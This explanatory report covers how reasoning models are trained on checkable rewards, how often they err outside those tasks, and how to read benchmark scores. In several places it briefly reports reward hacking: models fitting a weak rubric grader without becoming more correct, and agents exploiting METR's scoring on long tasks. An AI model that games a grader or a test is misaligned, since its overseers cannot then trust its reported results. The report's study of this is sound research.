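# Error rates of AI reasoning models outside their training domains, and how to check high-stakes answers independently

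## Reasoning models, checkable rewards and what counts as outside training

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For reasoning models, the scorer has mostly been a program that compares an answer with a key or runs a test, so the training tasks have mostly been ones that a program can mark, such as competition mathematics, coding exercises and multiple-choice science questions.

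People use the trained models to read contracts, suggest diagnoses and plan research, where a program usually can't grade the answer. Anyone who has to act on such an answer needs to know how often the models get that kind of work wrong, and how to check the answer without relying on the model that produced it. The error rate and the way to check both depend on what the training rewarded.

### From predicting words to solving problems

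A reasoning model starts out as an ordinary language model. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly receives a passage with the last word missing and has to supply it, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran this stage on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its technical report on one of the best-documented reasoning models. Developers then usually show the model some worked solutions before training it with reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this order the dominant recipe.

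Reasoning models became widely known with o1, which scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 had learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one failed. The model does this in text called its "chain of thought". Whether this amounts to reasoning in the ordinary sense is still disputed. John Pavlus's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how researchers at Apple called it an illusion, and such models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this report, "reasoning model" refers only to how a model was trained.

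### One problem, four answers

Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the answer in the key is 408. The model answers four times, and its attempts differ because its word choice is partly random.

| Attempt | Working | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408 | 408 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, total 398 | 398 | 0 | −1.73 |
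| C | 17 × 25 = 425, minus 17 is 408 | 408 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | 17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, total 408 | 408 | 1 | +0.58 |

A program gives each final answer 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. The last column compares each attempt with the others in its group. In the algorithm that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The training step then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words of A, C and D become slightly more likely in answer to this problem, and the words of B less likely. To keep each step small, the algorithm caps how much one update can gain by shifting the odds of an answer, and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

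The division gives rare outcomes more weight. If only one of the four attempts had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73. This extra weight is how a model that solves a hard problem once in many tries can come to solve it regularly. When all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Attempt D contains two mistakes that happen to cancel, so it earns the same reward as A. The program never checked the working, because DeepSeek based the accuracy reward on the final answer alone. DeepSeek put no constraint on the reasoning apart from a separate, equally weighted reward for placing the reasoning and answer between the right markers. Over many problems, a habit like D's will usually earn less reward than sound reasoning, because errors rarely cancel.

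DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rule-based rewards only, using 32 problems per step and sixteen attempts per problem. Over 10,400 steps, that came to about 5.3 million marked answers. R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, with more re-checking of earlier steps, although no one had shown it worked examples of this.

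Researchers disagree about what this process adds. Hu and colleagues describe one line of work in which the original model solves as many problems as the trained one when given enough attempts at each. This suggests that training mostly makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. In other experiments, trained models produced solutions that the original never did. Hu and colleagues point to a way both findings could be true, which is that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do only when earlier training has supplied the basic skills.

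### Checkable rewards and reward models

The score in the table is a checkable reward, which many papers call a "verifiable reward". *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for a method that scores answers with a checking function instead of the usual reward model.

A reward model is a neural network trained on pairs of responses, each labelled with the one people prefer, to give any new response a score. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models with checkable rewards. A checkable reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so it exists only for problems that come with a reference answer. A reward model uses only the prompt and the whole response, so it can also score a condolence letter or a travel plan. However, its score measures likely approval, so a fluent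 wrong answer can score highly.

Human judgment shaped DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness only indirectly. The company collected 66,000 pairs of responses, had its language model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the order shuffled, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training against this kind of score can lead to reward hacking, in which the model finds responses that score well without being better. DeepSeek therefore used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. It used no reward model for mathematics, code and logic.

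This largely explains why mathematics and code came first. Exams and programming contests had already produced large stocks of problems with answers or tests attached. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) names exact match and unit tests as the marking methods for these subjects. Both take little enough computation to repeat millions of times, and a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games, where the only check needed is who won.

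The same guide points out that checkable rewards can reward wrong answers, since a faulty program may pass if its tests are not thorough. Slow checking is also an obstacle, and DeepSeek held back from large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. Reasoning models seem to have advanced first in mathematics and code at least as much because answers there are easy to check as because language models are especially suited to those subjects.

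### Four ways to be outside

From here on, "outside the training domain" means different from the tasks that earned rewards, even if the subject is familiar. A model trained on trillions of words has processed many texts about tenancy law and cardiology, but its answers on either subject may never have been graded.

DeepSeek's list of the tasks used in R1's reinforcement learning helps define what counts as outside training. It includes about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all marked by rule, plus 66,000 general requests scored by reward models. A task can fall outside such a list in four ways.

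A question may fall outside training because its subject is new. "Within how many days must a landlord in Ohio return a deposit?" has a one-number answer that a program could easily mark, but DeepSeek mentions no legal questions among its rule-marked tasks. Health, medicine and all other subjects outside physics, chemistry and biology made up only 7.3% of the science questions, or roughly 1,600.

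A question can fall outside a model's training because it requires a new form of answer, even when the subject is familiar. For example, a model can answer "What is the sum of the first 50 odd numbers?" (2,500) by adding or by spotting a pattern, but "Prove that the first *n* odd numbers always sum to *n*²" requires an argument that holds for every *n*. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was too hard to determine. Similarly, writing a two-page legal memo differs in form from answering a multiple-choice question about the same statute.

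Real-world questions may leave out information needed to answer them, whereas exam problems normally include everything the solver needs. A nurse who types "What dose of this antibiotic should the patient get?" may have left out the patient's weight, kidney function and allergies, and the best reply is to ask for them. That reply would score zero if the answer key accepted only a number of milligrams.

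A question may also have no agreed right answer, such as whether a company should settle a lawsuit or go to trial. Two experienced lawyers can read the same file and disagree, and the outcome won't show which of them was right, because the company can take only one of the two paths. An answer key for such a question is impossible even in principle, so any reward has to rest on someone's judgment.

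Real work often combines these. A memo advising on settlement, written from an incomplete file in a field of law that no training task covered, is outside training in all four ways. It still helps to distinguish them, because a developer can close some gaps much more easily than others. A developer can cover a new subject by adding more questions with answers. A new form of answer needs a new kind of marker, and missing information needs training tasks that reward the model for asking. It may never be possible to build a marker for questions on which experts disagree.

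The effect of training on a narrow list of tasks was visible from the start. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of DeepSeek's report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that R1-Zero was limited in writing and open-domain question answering. They built the fuller R1 partly to fix this.

### What outsiders can know about the training

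Laboratories rarely publish their training tasks. OpenAI said that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model's performance kept improving with more computing power, but it named none of the tasks. DeepSeek disclosed more, including counts and descriptions by category and some samples of the data. Even developers have incomplete knowledge of what their models were trained to do. DeepSeek noticed that the web pages used to train its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up skills from them that DeepSeek did not intend to teach.

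Researchers therefore usually have to infer whether a task lies outside a model's training. They can ask whether a program could plausibly have marked answers to such a task, or write new questions after the model's release, though a new question may still be of a familiar kind. Calling a task "outside" because the model does badly on it is circular if that label is then used to explain the poor results.

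What counts as outside training also changes over time. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* listed tool use and software engineering as gaps for later versions to fill, and said that a training environment for tool use would not be hard to build. Proofs can also become part of training once someone writes them in a formal language, because proof-checking programs can then grade them.

The larger shift concerns tasks with no answer key. Developers now write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good response, then have a language model grade each criterion and combine the grades into a reward. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this method depends strongly on the quality of the grader. Rubrics can also improve the marking of mathematics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes some that penalize spurious steps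 that a right-or-wrong reward would let through, as it did for attempt D.

But the reward used in training may not track correctness. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions against one grader, then had a panel of three stronger models judge the results. With a weak grader, training scores climbed steeply, but the panel did not confirm the gains. The grader gave credit for half-met criteria or for points that a response only implied. Stronger graders reduced the problem but did not remove it. Where judges working without a rubric rated the trained responses worse overall, the responses had become more complete but less factually correct. A model can therefore be trained on medical questions and learn to satisfy a checklist rather than to answer correctly.

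### Where models stand in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, which runs to 17 million lines of machine-checkable code. The hypothesis was the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems that mathematicians have solved with AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Less than two years earlier, DeepSeek left proofs out of its training because it could not grade them.

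AI has progressed more slowly on open-ended tasks than on tasks with easily verified results, a gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, but says nobody knows whether this will happen.

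Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, propose another possible explanation for the unevenness besides the lack of a checkable answer. They suggest that it comes from mental functions that are hard to infer from behavior alone, such as social reasoning and monitoring one's own thinking, so the data models learn from contain little trace of them. The two explanations are compatible and predict trouble in many of the same places.

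The unevenness is also easy to underestimate, because benchmarks favor the same kinds of tasks as training does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares standard tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the tests suggest. Naam attributes part of the gap to test designers favoring tasks that a machine can mark as success or failure. Those tasks are also the easiest to reward in training, so most published scores measure models on tasks close to the ones they were trained on.

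## What a 74 percent score says about a single answer

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, but a person deciding whether to act usually has a single answer. The difference matters even in competition mathematics, where reasoning models are strongest. o1's 74% score on the 2024 AIME is now dated, but it is a good first example because OpenAI also published results from many attempts at each problem.

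### What repetition did to o1's errors

The 2024 AIME had two exams of 15 problems each, and OpenAI reported o1's average per exam. The "majority vote" in the table is the most frequent answer among the 64 attempts.

| Method | Problems solved, of 15 | Score | Share of the single-attempt misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 11.1 | 74% | – |
| Majority vote of 64 attempts | 12.5 | 83% | 36% |
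| Best of 1,000 attempts, as ranked by a learned scorer | 13.9 | 93% | 72% |

Single attempts missed 3.9 problems per exam and the vote missed 2.5, so 64 times the work removed only about a third of the misses. Whether voting helps depends on why attempts fail. If o1 makes a random error, such as an arithmetic slip, in one attempt out of four, the slips lead to various wrong answers and the right answer easily wins the vote. But if o1 sets up a geometry problem the same wrong way in most attempts, the wrong answer wins, and more attempts only make that more certain. An error that recurs like this when the same question is asked again is systematic. Most of o1's misses were systematic, since the vote did not remove them.

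A model can make a systematic error on a problem and still solve it on some attempts. The scorer could only pick an answer that some attempt had produced, so o1 must have found the right answer at least once on an average of at least 13.9 of the 15 problems. On one or two problems per exam, a wrong answer was more common than the right one. The scorer still picked the right answer on those problems, where adding more votes would have failed.

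On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, voting raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, which removed 3% of the misses, and its biology score fell slightly. The earlier o1-preview rose from 73.3% to 78.3%, which eliminated o1's four-point lead on single attempts. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The AIME results are evidence against this view, because o1-preview reached only 56.7% there even with 64 votes, far below o1's score on single attempts.

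Thirty problems are also a small sample. If each problem counts as either solved or unsolved by the model, the standard error of the score is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 30), or about 8 percentage points. A 95% range extends about 16 points either way, from 58% to 90%. Halving that margin would take 120 problems. More attempts at the same 30 would measure o1's average on them more precisely but would do little to predict its score on the next exam.

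Even a perfectly measured score describes only questions like the ones on the test. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that reliability claims should name the users and the conditions of use. On this view, a benchmark counts as evidence about someone's work if its questions match that work, or if somebody can justify the connection. A structural engineer may have good reason to think AIME problems resemble some design calculations, but it would be much harder to argue that they resemble a question about building regulations.

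### Three ways to count success

The 74% is a pass@1 score, the average chance that a single attempt is right. Two related measures describe what happens over several attempts. If a model has chance *p* of solving a certain problem, and its attempts are independent, then:

| Measure | What it gives | Formula for one problem |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Chance that a single attempt is right | p |
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k attempts is right | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ |
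| pass^k | Chance that all k attempts are right | pᵏ |

A benchmark averages the result over its problems. Averaging *p* first and then raising it to a power gives a different number.

In practice nobody knows *p*, so testers estimate these scores by counting. Suppose a model gets six of eight attempts right and the tester wants pass^4. There are 70 ways to choose four attempts from eight, and 15 of them contain only right ones, so the estimate is 15/70, or 21%. Putting the observed 75% into the formula instead gives 32%, and this shortcut overstates pass^k on average. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues use the counting method in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026). They also point out that for two attempts, the "at least one" and "both" scores always add up to twice the average score. If two models have the same average, the one with the higher "at least one" score therefore has a "both"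 score that is lower by the same amount.

pass@k suits work where something dependable can pick out the right attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard 999 failed proofs and keep the one that passes. pass^k suits a service that has to get the same request right every time, such as a hospital system that converts the same kind of prescription for one patient after another. A developer who advertises a high pass@k has told the hospital very little.

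### Two models that both score 74%

Two hypothetical models could each score 74%. An "even" model has a 74% chance of solving each problem, while a "split" model always solves 74% of the problems and never solves the rest. When the split model retries a problem it can't solve, it gives the same wrong answer.

| | Even model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 74% | 74% |
| pass@4 | 99.5% | 74% |
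| pass^4 | 30% | 74% |
| Majority vote of 64 attempts | Nearly 100% | 74% |
| Chance that an answer is right, once a second attempt has agreed with it | 89% or more | 74% |

Neither the benchmark score nor a single answer is enough to distinguish these models, and the chance of an error is 26% with either one. Asking the even model again is a useful check, because two attempts that agree are probably both right (89% likely even in the worst case, where every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer). Asking the split model again adds nothing, however often its answers agree. Its advantage is that it consistently fails on the same problems, so a user who learns which kinds it gets wrong can avoid using it for them.

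Real models fall in between. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It tested GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run on the remaining third.

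Faghih and colleagues looked for the same pattern when a user rewords a question. They took questions from six benchmarks, reworded each one several ways without changing its meaning, and tested more than twenty models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had average scores within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama 3 8B was 10 points better at getting all five phrasings of a question right and 9.3 points worse at getting at least one right. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, these two measures ranked the models differently in 53%.

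Rewording also exposed errors that repetition missed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. So asking again in different words is a better test of an answer than repeating the question. Scores from tests that repeat a single prompt, including most published pass^k scores, probably overstate how consistent a model will be for people who phrase things in their own way.

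The models in that experiment were mostly small, and most ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers turned on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by only 3 points, but the models became more dependable on 25% of the questions and less dependable on 32%. Larger models may behave differently. Still, a small change in the average is weak evidence that a new version will answer any given question as the old one did.

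### Small error rates over many steps

Longer analyses are more likely to contain an error. If an analysis takes ten steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and any error ruins the result, the whole analysis is right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). With 34 steps, it is right about half the time. For a ten-step analysis to be right 99% of the time, each step must be right about 99.9% of the time.

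This calculation assumes that errors are never corrected along the way, but reasoning models often go back and fix mistakes. It also assumes that every error matters. In the worked example of 17 × 24, attempt D reached the right answer because its two mistakes cancelled out. But anyone who reused its intermediate result, 17 × 20 = 350, would have carried a mistake into the next calculation. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count D as a reasoning failure despite its correct answer.

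The assumption that steps fail independently is the weakest of the three. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate success rates gave the wrong answer. Shared failures make a fully correct analysis more likely. If the ten steps always succeeded or failed together, its chance would be 98% instead of 82%. But shared failures also make a backup less effective. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1% if they work independently, but may both miss the full 10% if they overlook the same ones.

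### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The leading models solve nearly all AIME problems, so the test no longer distinguishes between them, and the major indices of model ability have dropped it. Researchers now have to look for errors elsewhere, and one group at Google DeepMind used questions that most people find easy.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from social media posts that showed new models failing at elementary tasks. The researchers sorted these failures into narrow skills and wrote new questions for each. A question had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a frontier model. In one, the model sees a photograph and has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the color of the third letter of each word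 in a neon sign. The finished test has 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants.

The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and solved at least one variant in every family. But when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related variants, their average fell to 85.8%, and individual scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models fell much further. Among twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest score for consistent success was 18.6%, even though each of the twelve solved at least one variant in 98.5% or more of the families.

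Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these errors than it did on text and symbols. This makes sense if the model misreads the image, since a longer chain of thought then works from a wrong description. Telling the model to think harder may therefore do little to correct a misread chart or scan.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so these scores do not give the error rate on ordinary easy questions. A random sample of everyday questions would probably produce higher scores. Zhao distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability, and this exam is much better suited to the first. The filter also favors questions that models get right only some of the time, so it may widen the gap between single and repeated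 success. Still, the exam shows that models scoring near 97% on single attempts can be inconsistent on tasks within their ability. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress by frontier models over the preceding six months.

### Agents that do the same job five times

An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, such as a web browser or a customer database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, running each task five times. Some tasks came from GAIA, which has 165 research-assistant tasks that require browsing and handling files. The others came from τ-bench, where the agent plays an airline's customer service desk and can issue refunds or change bookings.

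The Princeton researchers scored each task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency stayed low for all models. An overall reliability score, which also covered robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence ratings, improved only slightly over two years while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the more open-ended GAIA tasks.

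Errors can keep falling while consistency scores stay low, because the formula rewards doing the same thing every time. An agent that fails a task in all five runs scores 1 for consistency. If a better model solves that task in two of five runs, accuracy rises but consistency falls to 0.04. The low scores therefore partly reflect models starting to solve harder tasks. An agent that succeeded on every run of every task would also score 1 for consistency, so the two measures must eventually converge.

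Someone who uses the agent today still gets inconsistent results, though. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, the project's results page, reports a substantial gap for every model between pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k attempts succeed). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy.

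The agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail, for instance by having a database request time out. Many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. A tool failure usually produces an error message that the agent can respond to, but it gets no such signal when a new phrasing changes what it does.

### Calibration, and finding the wrong answers

If a model's stated confidence in each answer were reliable, users could check the doubtful answers and accept the others. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after each task. They grouped tasks with similar ratings and compared each group's average rating with its success rate.

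Calibration alone does not show which answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 74 right. The first model's stated confidence is 74% on every answer. The second's is 90% on 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and 10% on the other 20, of which 2 are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated. A reviewer has time to check 20 answers from each.

| | First model | Second model |
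|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 74% on all 100 | 90% on 80, 10% on 20 |
| Total errors | 26 | 26 |
| Errors among the 20 answers checked | About 5, since the reviewer has to choose at random | 18, since the reviewer checks the 10% group |
| Errors left in the other 80 | About 21 | 8 |

The second model's advantage is called discrimination. Researchers measure it by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right answer has the higher confidence.

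In the Princeton tests, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. On open-ended work, a recent model's confidence can therefore be a fair guide to how many of its answers are wrong but a poor guide to which ones, so a person who reviews only the answers a model flags as doubtful may miss errors.

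A faulty answer key can distort these measurements. Earlier work had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. Calibration looked markedly better on those 26. When the key is wrong, a model that is confident and correct looks overconfident. But 26 tasks is a small sample, and the team tried only one set of supporting software per benchmark. Their finding that calibration and discrimination can diverge is better supported than any ranking of models based on these tests.

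### How long a task can be before the agent fails

METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Neither figure measures how long an agent works or can work unattended. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks from about 80 families, typically with eight attempts per task.

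The famous numbers are 50% horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 40 minutes for o1, about 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

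A 50% chance of success is a low standard for work that matters, and a model can meet a higher standard only on much shorter tasks. METR uses a logistic curve, in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Success rates of 50%, 80% and 99% correspond to odds of 1 to 1, 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, so 99% is 3.3 times as far from 50% along that line as 80% is. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours, the curve would put its 99% horizon at about 12 minutes.

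METR explains that it publishes no 99% horizons because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could swing the result. The curve is also doubtful for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. The 12 minutes in the example falls between those lengths, so the true figure could be very different. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which would mean that the length of work a model can do dependably is also increasing fast.

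The estimates are also shaky for long tasks. Lee reports that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. In May, METR still warned on its page that its collection could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks, but according to the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agent had exploited the scoring instead of doing the job.

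All these horizons come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but had very different absolute lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

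## How far training on checkable tasks carries over to other work

Most of a lawyer's or a doctor's work can't be scored automatically. Training on checkable tasks helps a model with this work to the extent that it teaches better ways of working through any problem, rather than skills specific to mathematics and code.

Some of what a model learns from checkable tasks should carry over to other work, because the model uses the same internal numbers to write about every subject. If re-checking a sum leads to more correct answers in algebra, training makes that step more likely, and the model may then also re-check the total when it adds up damages in a contract claim. Splitting a long problem into parts could carry over in the same way. But algebra problems don't teach contract law, and when answers are graded against a key, a clear explanation and a muddled one earn the same reward if both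 reach the right answer. Clarity, tact and the willingness to say "I don't know" may still change as side effects, but the training doesn't reward improvements in them.

Those side effects can be large even when models perform equally well on the rewarded skill. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims, using two versions of the reward. One depended on whether the proposed example broke the claim's conclusion. The other added partial credit, for instance for meeting some of the claim's conditions. Both resulting models solved half of the test problems. The researchers then gave each model 347 true theorems. The model trained without partial credit recognized 65% of them as true, and the other model only 34%. Training had used only false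 claims, so neither reward covered this skill, and the difference did not show up in the counterexample test scores.

### The same recipe with different prompts and rewards

Developers usually train models on mathematics with an answer key and on conversation with a reward model. The prompts and the reward therefore change together, and nobody can tell which one caused an effect. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, starting each run from the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same optimizer and number of prompts (5,000). The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web (mostly science, with some business, economics and history), or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model.

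In the table, MATH500 has 500 competition problems and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended instructions, and its score is how often a judging model chooses the tested model's response over GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for response length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
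| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The mathematics and programming scores hardly depended on the kind of training. Training on chat prompts raised the MATH500 score about as much as training on competition problems did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training gave a slightly higher score on the harder AIME problems (14.3%) than chat training did (11.7%).

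The AlpacaEval scores differ much more. Training on mathematics raised the score from 4.3 to 27.2 in the first five passes through the data, but only to 29.9 in the next ten. Training on chat prompts raised it from 42.4 to 61.2 over those same ten passes. Using more checkable questions didn't produce a much higher score either. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many web prompts with an answer check, scored 30.3.

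Both the prompts and the reward contributed to the gap. Replacing the answer check with the reward model added 4.4 points when the prompts were mathematics and 12.7 when they were web questions. Two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reader cares about, so training on a reward model's scores adds little there. The order of training also mattered. When the researchers trained the chat-trained model further on mathematics with an answer check, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2.

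AlpacaEval measures what a judge prefers, though, and the reward model had itself learned from preferences, so training with it naturally raises the score. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the models in the same order but gave the chat-trained one 21.9 and the mathematics-trained one 8.9, a gap of 13 points instead of 31. Yin and colleagues did not measure how often the open-ended answers were false. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, mathematics training with an answer check left the score unchanged at 43.4%.

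The jump in HumanEval scores may also overstate how much training on mathematics improved programming ability. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9 before the training and 87.2 after it. Its first score was far below that of the smaller 4B model, more likely because it often failed to present its program in a form the test could run than because it was so much worse at programming. Any training that taught it to answer properly would have fixed that. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, gained less than two points from mathematics training, rising from 54.9 to 56.7.

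The researchers checked this possibility directly for mathematics by sorting the wrong answers on MATH500 into format errors and reasoning errors. Training on chat requests cut reasoning errors from 26.6% of the problems to 20.0%, while format errors fell only from 1.8% to 0.8%. So better reasoning did carry over, at least from chat to mathematics.

### Which subjects help which

Chat requests differ greatly from competition problems, but transfer can also fail between subjects that a program can mark equally well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable examples in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which the model works out a program's input or output without running it. The researchers trained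 copies of two Qwen2.5 models, each on 3,000 examples from a single domain, then tested each copy on all six.

The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training examples came from other domains, but they improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless the training included them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so further training in almost any domain could bring that knowledge out. They inferred this from how such models are usually trained and did not measure what was in these models' training data. If they are right, training in other subjects would help little in a specialist field that rarely appears on the web. Training on other domains also raised scores much less on the hardest mathematics and code tests than on the easy ones.

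A high score in mathematics doesn't guarantee competence at logic. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mostly on mathematics, got 47.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 34.9% for the GURU model of the same size. But on Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, it scored 0.5, compared with 45.2 for the GURU model, which had been trained on such puzzles.

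Training on harder problems can reduce performance in other domains. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model mainly on difficult mathematics problems instead of the full range, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its HumanEval coding score fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

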